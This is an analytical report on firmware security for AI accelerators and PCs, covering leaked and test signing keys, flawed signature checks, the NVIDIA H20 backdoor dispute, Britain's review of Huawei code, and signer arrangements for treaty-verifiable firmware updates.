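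The damage also reached companies other than the one that lost the keys. After an earlier leak of Lenovo firmware in 2022, Binarly found the same Boot Guard key on machines from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Intel explained that some production systems had used example keys from its reference code, although each manufacturer should have generated its own. Binarly also listed Supermicro among the companies affected by the MSI leak. Supermicro disputed this, according to PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*. In March 2025, Boot Guard keys from another manufacturer, Clevo, were found in a firmware update package, according to slides from a UEFI Forum (2025) conference.

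In 2024 Binarly found an even more careless version of the same mistake. American Megatrends (AMI) supplies computer makers with start-up firmware containing test keys, which the makers are supposed to replace before selling their devices. Many never did, although some of the keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* counts 22 such keys on almost 900 types of device, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. The secret half of one key had leaked onto a public website. Anyone who has it can get malicious start-up code past secure boot on a machine that trusts that key.

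By September 2024, users had uploaded 10,095 different firmware images to Binarly's free checking service, and 791 of them (about 8 per cent) contained a test key. They came from laptops, enterprise servers, medical devices and voting machines. Users chose which images to upload, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but Binarly found similar rates in its own collection.

A manufacturer can replace a test key with a firmware update, since the key isn't stored in fuses. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies coordinate such repairs, notified several manufacturers on 23 May 2024. Its *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) records that Supermicro reported a fix by 2 July. Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products, which presumably leaves their owners to repair them with a tool that Microsoft and others published. AMI said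 it provides the test keys for development only. Phoenix, another firmware supplier, said that every company in the business had at some time had a customer who failed to replace test keys. By January 2025, Lenovo, HP and Acer had not given CERT a statement.

### Faulty and missing signature checks

Even a secret key gives little protection if the chip checks signatures badly. Google researchers found such a flaw in how AMD's CPUs check microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. The flaw let someone with administrator rights load microcode that AMD had never signed. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists the affected designs as Zen 1 to Zen 5, AMD's main processor generations since 2017.

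The flaw undermined AMD's confidential computing, a feature meant to keep out the server's administrator, because the administrator could exploit it. According to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*, the researchers reported the flaw on 25 September 2024 and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later. The companies disclosed it in early 2025.

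AMD's fix did not complete the repair. The faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, which AMD can't rewrite, so the owner has to install start-up firmware that works around it. Ubuntu warns that this firmware must come from the computer's manufacturer and that an operating-system update alone is not enough. Other companies in the supply chain can do little to help. Red Hat, a major supplier of Linux, acknowledges in *CVE-2024-36347*, its notice about part of the flaw, that it has little or no insight into the binary code it passes on from chip companies.

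However, AMD states in its bulletin that customers can use a confidential virtual machine's attestation report to check whether the server has the fix. A verifier in a governance scheme could do the same and refuse evidence from servers without it. This makes attestation more useful against owners who are slow to install the fix or lie about having done so, although the verifier still has to trust AMD that the new code works.

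Some GPUs have run firmware without checking it. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack by other researchers on Mali GPUs, which the British company Arm designs mainly for phones and other small devices. The driver loads firmware into a control processor inside the GPU without any signature check. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel could therefore install malicious firmware, copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second, and alter the results of AI models without any outward sign. The attack doesn't require physical access to the device.

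Hasan proposes adding a signature check and rollback protection to the device's most privileged software, which would require no new hardware. He tested this only in emulation, so his figure of 1.34 milliseconds per check is weak evidence of the speed on real devices. He does not report any fix by Arm. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do check the corresponding firmware, so the attack would not transfer directly to them, but it does show how much a GPU's control processor can do once someone replaces its code.

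Adding a check may introduce new mistakes. In *Your Firmware Has Arrived*, Wu, Wang and colleagues studied firmware updates on embedded devices and traced many vulnerabilities to incomplete or incorrect verification steps. They note that existing firmware analysis tools aren't designed to find this kind of error.

### Flaws in properly signed firmware

A company can guard its keys and check signatures correctly, and still sign code with security holes. According to Binarly's data on suppliers of business equipment, about 20 per cent of firmware updates contain at least two or three previously disclosed vulnerabilities. An owner who promptly installs the newest signed version may therefore still be running code with known flaws. Binarly also reported many vulnerabilities in Intel's reference code, but Intel judged them to be outside its threat model, and a vendor may never fix a flaw that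 it doesn't regard as a security problem.

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to run a server remotely, can also have firmware that is signed but flawed. An outside attacker who took over the BMC through such a flaw would gain the operator's control over the GPU's settings and firmware version. In a governance scheme, an honest owner might then appear to be cheating.

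### How long repairs took

| Failure | What an attacker needed | Repair by the vendor | Devices already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's unrestricted driver, 2021 | The card and a copy of the driver | About two months, in new cards | Owners could keep using the driver |
| MSI's leaked keys, 2023 | The keys and administrator rights | Advice to use official downloads | Withdrawing the keys may take years or be impossible |
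| Test keys in computers, 2024 | The secret half of a test key and access to the machine | Supermicro had a fix within six weeks of CERT's notice | Repairable by a firmware update, if one exists |
| AMD's microcode check, 2025 | Administrator rights | About two and a half months, plus the manufacturers' time | Repairable by a firmware update |
| Mali's missing check, 2025 | Control of the operating system's kernel | None reported | Perhaps repairable, but only an emulation supports this |

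Two and a half months is a respectable time for repairing a processor, but it could be long enough to break a rule about AI training. Suppose an owner with 10,000 accelerators found a similar flaw on the same day as the vendor. Before the fix existed, the owner could run the chips for 18 million chip-hours:

`10,000 chips × 75 days × 24 hours = 18,000,000 chip-hours`

An owner who found a firmware flaw before anyone else and told nobody could exploit it for longer. The vendor usually learns of flaws from researchers who want them fixed, and a dishonest owner would not want to report one.

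Updates are still the only practical way to repair millions of chips without replacing them. But they require the vendor to be able to change the code on every chip, which is itself dangerous. NVIDIA's faulty driver gave every RTX 3060 owner the same way around the limiter in a single release. Anyone who steals a vendor's signing key, or can force the vendor to use it, could also change the code on many chips. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring independent tests before each release, but this would delay repairs for flaws that are already public.

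### From gaming cards to data centres

The mining limiter is relevant mainly because it tested a vendor restriction against owners who wanted to defeat it. NVIDIA sold those cards to anonymous customers worldwide and had no regular contact with them afterwards. It sells H100s to fewer, larger customers who need its support and want to buy the next generation, so it could put far more pressure on them to update. The H100 also has rollback protection and attestation, which would make it easier to block a bad release and detect anyone still using it. But a state or a well-funded company would have much more skill and money for defeating a restriction than cryptocurrency miners did.

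Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise. Smith describes its distinctive pattern of constant, almost random memory access, which games and most other computing tasks don't share. A restriction on AI training would have to distinguish training from other AI work that uses much the same arithmetic, so the limiter's record is probably too optimistic a guide to such restrictions. The record may be too pessimistic a guide to a simple licence that turns the whole chip on or off.

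The evidence from PCs applies most directly to the servers around the accelerators. Fujitsu told CERT that the test keys affected its data-centre servers, and AMD's faulty check affects its EPYC server processors. An H100 relies on a CPU from AMD or Intel for confidential computing, so a flaw in the CPU can expose data before it reaches the GPU. The AMD flaw may also affect an accelerator, the Instinct MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU cores in one package. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36347*, a vulnerability database entry, lists the MI300A. The database is a weak source, and a language model wrote the entry's title, but the listing is plausible because the MI300A's CPU cores use the Zen 4 design.

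Cases in which PC companies leaked keys or forgot to replace them are harder to extrapolate to accelerators. PC firmware passes through a chip company, a firmware supplier and a computer maker, and each of them can make these mistakes. NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware itself, which removes many of the opportunities for such mistakes, but more chips depend on each key.

None of these cases involved H100 firmware. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have studied PC firmware for decades, while much of the H100's firmware is closed and the chip costs too much for most independent researchers to experiment on.

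## Could a vendor hide a backdoor in firmware, and would anyone find it?

NVIDIA released its unrestricted mining driver by mistake, and the PC makers lost their keys to thieves or through carelessness. A vendor could also add a hidden function to its firmware on purpose. Every chip that accepted the vendor's key would run that firmware, because its signature would be genuine.

NVIDIA can therefore technically put a backdoor in an H100, and any other company that signs its own firmware can do the same to its own chips. Whether a government could force NVIDIA to do it, whether NVIDIA would want to, and whether it ever has are separate questions. People arguing about NVIDIA's H20 chip in the summer of 2025 often conflated them.

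### One file for everyone, or a special one

The vendor could send the same file to all its customers. The backdoor would then need a way to recognise its target, such as a date, an unusual input or a particular chip's identity. Each H100 has its own identity key, so a backdoor on a million chips could in principle stay dormant on all but the thousand that one customer had bought. All the chips would pass remote attestation, because they would all report the hash that NVIDIA had published. The disadvantage for the vendor is that every customer, competitor and security researcher gets a copy of the file and can study it for years.

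Alternatively, the vendor could sign a second version of the firmware and deliver it only to the target. Far fewer people could examine this file, but its hash would differ from everyone else's, so the target could expose it by comparing hashes with another customer. A verifier might also notice that the hash was missing from NVIDIA's list of reference values, unless NVIDIA added it or made its checking service pass it anyway.

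The vendor would also have to get the special file onto the chip. The firmware for the GSP, the processor that runs a Hopper GPU day to day, comes in driver packages that anyone can download, so the target would have to accept a package that wasn't public. This is plausible, because software companies sometimes give a large customer a private fix for a problem that nobody else has. Such a fix would be a good place to hide a backdoor, and the next ordinary update would overwrite the evidence.

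### Could a government demand one?

In the best-known American test of this power, a federal court ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of the phone's operating system that would let investigators guess the passcode without limit, and the order allowed Apple to tie this version to that one phone. Apple fought the order. In March the FBI dropped the case because it had found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign a targeted update.

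HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* likens NVIDIA's stand on backdoors to Apple's. But Apple could argue its case in public. An order about chips in a Chinese data centre would presumably come from an intelligence agency and be secret, so outsiders might never learn of it. It is unclear whether American law would allow the government to give a chip designer such an order.

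Chinese law is more explicit. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and as written, that requirement covers Huawei. Huawei's founder has said the company would refuse to install a backdoor, but nobody outside the company can test that promise.

A government may also get what it wants without an order, because a company with a lot at stake in its decisions might well listen to an informal request. The US government decides which chips NVIDIA may sell to China, and it has changed the rules several times. In April 2025 it began to require an export licence for the H20, which NVIDIA expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). In July the government let sales resume. In December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in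 return for a 25 per cent share, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the US government sets policy and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He was talking about export controls to senators who wanted to know how restricted chips were reaching China, but a Chinese official could still wonder how the company would answer a secret request made in the name of national security.

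### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a Hopper GPU that NVIDIA slowed down to meet American export limits so that it could sell the chip in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law.

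In the statement TRT World quotes, the CAC gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips have mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The CAC did not name the experts or publish any code or test results.

Neither point shows that the H20 contains a backdoor. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, had not become law. The journalist Rob Thubron reports in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* that some experts think the technology for real-time tracking is already in the chips, but that is a claim about what the hardware could do with the right software. Petrie similarly argued that the H100 already had the essential parts for a licensing scheme, but he was proposing that NVIDIA write the firmware for it, not claiming that NVIDIA had done so.

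Other Chinese commentators ranged from cautious to bold. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports that Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, discussed only what would follow if the chips had such risks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with reported links to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that a hardware backdoor could shut the H20 down remotely. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports that the account also called the chip neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and advised Chinese buyers to avoid it. The account seems to have wanted to put people off the H20 for any available reason.

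NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The following week, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He cited the failure of the Clipper Chip and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also argued that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

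Reber's post contains no technical evidence either. He wrote that product security depends on "independent validation", but he didn't name anyone who had validated the H20 or describe any findings. A blog post couldn't prove that a chip has no backdoor, though, and he was writing for American lawmakers as much as for Beijing. Letting outside reviewers read the source code would have been stronger evidence.

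Independent commentators mostly doubted the accusation. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, reported it without saying whether he believed it. In the comments, one reader quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, who doubted there was a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail. Other readers asked how a remote shutdown would work, since a GPU relies on its server for network access and a data centre can block outside connections. A chip that stopped unless it kept receiving "stay alive" messages would avoid this problem, but its owner would soon notice.

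Those are good objections to the idea of a function triggered by a command sent over the internet, but they don't rule out one that acts on a set date or responds to a special value hidden in ordinary data. NVIDIA also supplies network cards for many of the same servers, and blocking the GPU from the network is less reassuring when the same company signs the firmware for the GPU and the network card. None of these commentators reported examining the H20's firmware.

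### Who gains, and what the buyers did

NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason not to install a backdoor. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), and a proven backdoor would probably end sales there and damage them everywhere else. American intelligence agencies might still want one. The research firm Wirescreen reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records and found some 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, sought NVIDIA products, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. A backdoor in those products would be very useful to an agency that wanted to watch or disrupt such work.

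An employee or a foreign intelligence service might also insert a backdoor without the company's knowledge. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, after hearing from NVIDIA's general counsel in December 2026, said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips. He was criticising its export compliance, so his remark is weak evidence of how well NVIDIA guards its firmware, but it suggests that even the company's own government doesn't take its internal controls for granted.

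After the summons, Beijing pushed Chinese companies away from the H20 and towards domestic chips. The US has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including the H200, but by November 2026 NVIDIA was selling only small numbers of H200s there, partly because the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases. Fear of a backdoor would explain Beijing's behavior, but a desire to give Huawei the market would explain it just as well.

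*Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that parts of China's defence industry kept looking for NVIDIA products regardless. This is weak evidence that Chinese security services had not found a working backdoor, since they would probably have stopped the search if they had. Procurement records mostly show attempts to buy, often for a single server, and many of the attempts in Wirescreen's review date from before the summons. A laboratory that keeps its server off every network may also have accepted the risk.

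NVIDIA's position has shifted a little. In the 2025 post, Reber contrasted kill switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user". The company has since said that some foreign cloud companies must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. These companies know about the tool, so it isn't a backdoor, but it won't be optional for them. It is also unclear whether the tool provides data directly to NVIDIA. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that it doesn't, but NVIDIA describes an agent that sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service.

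By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have published technical evidence that could settle the dispute. The public record supports the claim that NVIDIA could build a remote shutdown into the H20, but not the claim that it has done so.

### Looking inside a closed file

Researchers don't need the vendor's help to study firmware that they can download. They reverse engineer it with tools that turn the machine code into something a specialist can slowly read. This has an advantage over reading source code, because they examine the same file that the chip runs. But the volume of code can be large. NVIDIA once added 62 megabytes of GSP firmware to the Linux firmware collection at once, without the names and comments that help programmers follow source code. Some code is also unavailable to reverse engineers, such as code fixed in the silicon or firmware that the vendor encrypts.

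A deliberate backdoor can look like a mistake. For example, a missing check on the length of a message can let an attacker in, and whoever discovers it will probably report it as a bug. The vendor then fixes it, and nobody learns whether an engineer left the check out on purpose.

Testing means running the firmware, feeding it many inputs and watching for odd behaviour. This finds plenty of accidental flaws, because many different inputs usually set them off. A backdoor can wait for a single secret value. Suppose that value is a 64-bit number, and a laboratory tries a billion random numbers a second for a year:

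`10^9 per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^16 attempts`

There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so the laboratory has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the right one. With a 128-bit value the chance is about 1 in 10^22.

A vendor can also write firmware that follows the rules only during tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with engine software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only then, and the cars passed certification for years. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust fumes on the road, without reading the code.

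Certification for accelerators has a narrow purpose. The H100 has a Level 2 certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia get it. An accredited laboratory checks that a defined part of the product uses approved encryption and handles its keys properly, but doesn't search the rest of the firmware for hidden functions. Nvidia's *Security and Compliance* page also lists Indian and American customs programmes and a questionnaire for cloud providers, which have even less to do with what the GSP's code does.

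NVIDIA has also spoken publicly about formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of testing. A case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools, describes how NVIDIA's engineers adopted SPARK, a programming language built for such proofs, for some security-critical firmware. A proof can cover every possible input, including the one secret value that a laboratory would never guess, but it covers only the properties the engineers chose to specify. For example, they might prove that a program never reads memory outside its own area, but a hidden function that stayed within that area would still pass. Outsiders would also need the source code, which is closed, to check the proof.

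### What Britain learned from reading Huawei's code

A vendor can let selected outsiders read its source code if they promise to keep it confidential. Britain reviewed Huawei's code this way for more than a decade and published the results.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an arrangement that allowed Huawei to supply British telephone networks. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its premises met the government's standards for a secure facility, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). Its staff had British security clearances and could read source code that ordinary customers never saw. The Oversight Board, which included officials, network operators and Huawei, reported every year to the national security adviser.

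The laboratory was probably not lenient toward Huawei, even though Huawei owned it. Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The later reports were also very critical of Huawei.

In 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks to its national security. It repeated this in its *2016 Annual Report* and in its third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), but its *Annual Report 2018* offered only limited assurance.

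Part of the trouble was that the centre couldn't match the source code to the products. Huawei gave it source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built elsewhere. To show that the two matched, the centre had to build the source itself and compare the result with the binary Huawei shipped. Two builds of the same source are rarely identical, even if nobody has tampered with them, because compilers (the programs that translate source code into binaries) can record dates and folder names, and the result also depends on the exact version of every tool. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for the centre to repeat reliably. The centre's engineers could therefore spend months on source code without being sure that any British network ran it. A reproducible build would solve this problem.

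In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence", as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes one product that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Whenever someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to track down and fix every affected copy.

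In its sixth report, in 2020, the Board again gave only limited assurance about the long term, although the centre had become better at its job. The Board also disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, Converge Digest reports, and had still seen nothing to make it confident in Huawei's plan to improve. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that in 2021 the Board noted "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years.

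The government had already decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American sanctions, not a discovery in Banbury. The sanctions were going to force Huawei to get its chips elsewhere, and British experts doubted that they could vouch for the altered products.

The 2019 report stated that the defects were not believed to be the result of Chinese state interference. This is reassuring about Huawei's intentions, but much less so about the safety of its equipment. An intelligence service doesn't need to plant a backdoor if it can exploit an ordinary flaw, and this code had many. Bad code also makes a deliberate flaw easier to pass off as a mistake. Still, the Board had years of evidence of poor engineering and published no evidence of sabotage, so poor engineering is the better explanation for the defects.

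The arrangement succeeded in uncovering problems that nobody outside Huawei would otherwise have known about, but it was slow. Almost eight years passed between the centre's opening and the Board's first serious warning, whereas NVIDIA releases new GSP firmware with its drivers several times a year.

### Clean source code and a dirty compiler

Even if reviewers read every line of a vendor's source code, find nothing wrong, and build a file identical to the one the vendor shipped, the firmware might still contain a backdoor. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

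His trick depended on the compiler, which is usually written in the language it translates, so an older copy of the compiler builds the new one. It went like this:

1. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and added a secret way in.
2. He altered it again so that it recognised its own source code and added both alterations to any new copy of itself.
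3. He built this compiler once and installed the binary.
4. He removed the alterations from the source code.

Anyone who then read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find no sign of the backdoor. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from this clean source would compile it with the altered binary, which would produce another altered binary.

Thompson did plant a compiler backdoor inside his own organisation, according to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on his lecture. Colleagues noticed a problem only because a bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. They rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code and removed the backdoor without meaning to.

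Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015). He added that such tricks get harder to detect in lower-level code, and he mentioned microcode, which is not far below accelerator firmware.

David Wheeler's doctoral thesis describes a partial remedy for the compiler backdoor in Thompson's lecture. A reviewer builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's binary exactly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both compilers. The reviewer needs the compiler's source code as well as the firmware's.

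Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that is absent from the source code, but not that such backdoors are common. A vendor with closed firmware doesn't need one, because it can put the hidden function in its private source code. Compilers become a serious concern only after reviewers have the source code and can match it to the binary, which Britain struggled to do with Huawei.

### What finding nothing is worth

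A review that finds no backdoor should make people less worried, but by how much depends on how likely it was to find one. Let `p` be the probability of a backdoor before the review, and `d` the probability that the review would find it if it were there. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that a backdoor exists after the review has found nothing is:

`p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)`

Take somebody who starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor (an invented figure):

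| Chance that the review would find a backdoor | Remaining chance that one exists |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If the vendor is competent and wants to hide a backdoor, random testing by outsiders probably belongs near the top of this table, so finding nothing barely lowers the probability that one exists. A long source review with matching binaries might belong in the middle. The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody has a reliable way to measure `d` for a skilled vendor. Repeating a review may not help much, because two teams that read the same source code would both miss a function that the compiler adds.

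The Crypto AG case is some reason to keep `d` low. For decades, this Swiss company sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Some customers were suspicious but kept buying. Journalists established the full story only in 2020, from leaked internal histories rather than by inspecting a machine.

China's government has published no technical finding about the H20 since the summons. Its silence is more informative than anyone else's because it has the chips, skilled laboratories and an obvious interest in embarrassing NVIDIA. This counts against a backdoor that a good laboratory could find in a year or so. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a security service that found a backdoor might keep quiet and feed false information through it. It also tells us nothing about the H100s in an American or European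 data centre, which could have different firmware.

All such evidence also goes out of date when the vendor updates the firmware. A review of version 5 doesn't cover version 6, which the vendor can sign a day later. The owner can refuse to install version 6 and keep the code that the reviewers approved, but then the flaws that version 6 would have fixed remain.

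## What would let rival parties trust the same signed firmware?

Suppose the United States and China both relied on NVIDIA's H100s to check compliance with a treaty. Each would want to know what the firmware does, that the other side's chips run the same version, and that nobody can secretly replace the firmware after a review.

### Source code, builds and logs

If a vendor publishes its firmware's source code, anyone can search it for bugs and hidden functions. This helps against a careless vendor or an employee who hides something in the code, but does little against a dishonest vendor, which can publish clean code and ship a binary built from something else. Owners and outside attackers can also read the code, and may find a flaw before friendly reviewers do. Vendors also worry about trade secrets, though Baker and colleagues suspect that disclosure would harm them less than it seems,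 because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading chips.

A reproducible build lets independent parties turn the same source code into an identical binary. The vendor publishes the exact version of every tool it used and removes whatever makes two builds differ, for instance by setting the clock to an agreed date and sorting files in a fixed order. Laboratories in Washington and Beijing can then build the firmware themselves and should get the same hash. They compare the files without the signature, because only the vendor can produce it. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, can rebuild most of its tens of thousands of packages this way, so a chip company could presumably do the same for a few firmware files. Britain's Huawei evaluation centre lacked reproducible builds. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,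 wanted chip owners to be able to compile updates from open source code.

Reproducible builds catch a vendor that ships something other than its published code, and an attacker who has tampered with the vendor's build servers. But they only cover versions that people know about. The vendor, or a government leaning on it, could still sign a special version for one customer. A transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not alter, makes this much harder:

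1. The vendor submits the hash of each release, and the log's operator adds it to the end of the list.
2. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any old entry would change the root.
3. Independent witnesses, ideally some in each rival country, check that the new list extends the old one, and then sign the root.
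4. A verifier that receives an attestation report asks for proof that the firmware's hash is in the list.

For a log of 1,024 releases, the proof needs only 10 hashes (2^10 = 1,024), or 320 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The operator can't show the US government one list and the Chinese government another unless the witnesses sign both.

A log exposes a secret release, whether it comes from the vendor, its government or a thief with the signing key. It doesn't show that a release is safe, and a government could still have its vendor hide a flaw in the version that everybody gets. Stopping an owner from going back to an old, flawed release requires rollback protection, because that release is in the log too.

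Apple already runs a log like this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Since 2024 it has logged the software releases that run on these servers and published the binaries for researchers to inspect. An iPhone won't send data to a server unless the server attests that it is running software in the log. In January 2026 Apple and Google said that Apple's AI features would keep running on this system after Apple adopted Google's Gemini models. However, Apple has published the source code of only a few components, so outsiders can't rebuild the rest. It also designs the chips, signs the software and writes the iPhone code that checks the log. The system would make it hard for Apple to target one user secretly, but a rival government would want parties other than Apple to control more of it.

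### Two signatures out of three

A log reveals a bad release only after somebody has signed it. A chip could block a bad release before it loads by requiring signatures from several parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for this check. The chip hashes the firmware, ignores signatures from unauthorised parties, counts each authorised party once, and accepts the firmware if at least k of the n authorised parties have validly signed it. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar option for approving governance rules before a device loads them.

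If n parties have one vote each and a release needs k votes, any k parties can approve it and any n − k + 1 can block it. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the votes needed to block at n − k, which is one too few.) Suppose the three signers are NVIDIA, the American government and the Chinese government, and the chip requires two signatures. No signer can release or block firmware alone. A thief has to steal two keys, and if one signer loses its key, the other two can still release firmware.

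But NVIDIA and the American government together hold two of the three signatures, which is enough to approve an update. If Washington can compel or persuade NVIDIA to sign, it can put whatever it likes into the firmware without China's consent. The two could even use an update to remove China from the list of signers, because in Petrie and Aarne's design an update can change who approves later ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more sweeping changes, which would let China block its own removal if changing the list took all three.

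| Rule | Who can force a release through | Who can block one | An urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor signs alone | The vendor, or its government through it | The vendor | Fast |
| Any two of the three | Any pair, including the vendor and its own government | Any pair | Fast, if one government agrees |
| All three | Only all three together | Each of them | As slow as the slowest signer |
| Both governments, no vote for the vendor | The two governments together | Either government | As slow as the slower government |

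The last two rules protect China much better than the second. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could agree on rules that throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. The last rule also covers the possibility that the vendor and its government may act together. NVIDIA would still have to write the code, so it could delay a release by not writing it.

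Suppose NVIDIA finds a flaw that lets chip owners bypass the treaty's checks. If any two signatures are enough, NVIDIA and Washington can release a repair the next day. But Beijing may distrust the repair and tell Chinese companies not to install it. The flaw would then remain on the chips that worry Washington most.

If NVIDIA and the American and Chinese governments all have to sign, NVIDIA must show both governments a repair before releasing it. Comparing the repair with the old version would reveal the flaw, and an agency of either government could exploit it while its colleagues were still reviewing the repair. I don't see a way to give a rival a real review without giving it some warning of the flaw, though a short deadline would limit the damage.

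### Revoking the vendor's authority

Adding signers is pointless if the chip still accepts firmware signed by the vendor alone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose revoking the vendor's usual authority to sign updates. Companies normally revoke keys that have been stolen, but here the chip would reject the vendor's key even though nobody has stolen it.

Baker and colleagues also mention that revocation might transfer the power to approve firmware to a verifier. But under a treaty, the verifier of Chinese data centres might be American, and China would hardly let the United States alone approve their firmware. Transferring that power to several signers seems more realistic.

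This would be difficult on a chip like the H100. The chip would need somewhere to store the new signers' keys, and outsiders would have to confirm that it accepts no other key from NVIDIA, such as one for debugging. The revocation code is also NVIDIA's, and some of it is probably fixed in the boot ROM, so NVIDIA would have to cooperate and somebody would have to check its work. NVIDIA would also keep its other roles in attestation, including certifying the chips' keys.

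### Frozen firmware stays broken

The signers could also revoke every key and end all updates. That would prevent secret changes to the firmware, but it would also prevent repairs. Researchers find flaws in signed firmware so often that freezing a large program like the GSP's would be reckless.

The 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues contains a milder version of the same conflict. To protect owners from ever harsher rules, they suggested that a chip could always go back to one permanently approved firmware version with a minimal rule, such as a limit on cluster size. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that nobody could patch a security flaw in that version without the owner's cooperation.

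The opposite policy is to force updates. Each release could expire, perhaps after a month at first, and a chip without a newer release would lock. This would get repairs installed, but it would also let any party with a veto over new releases shut chips down. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the next release, and everyone else's chips would lock.

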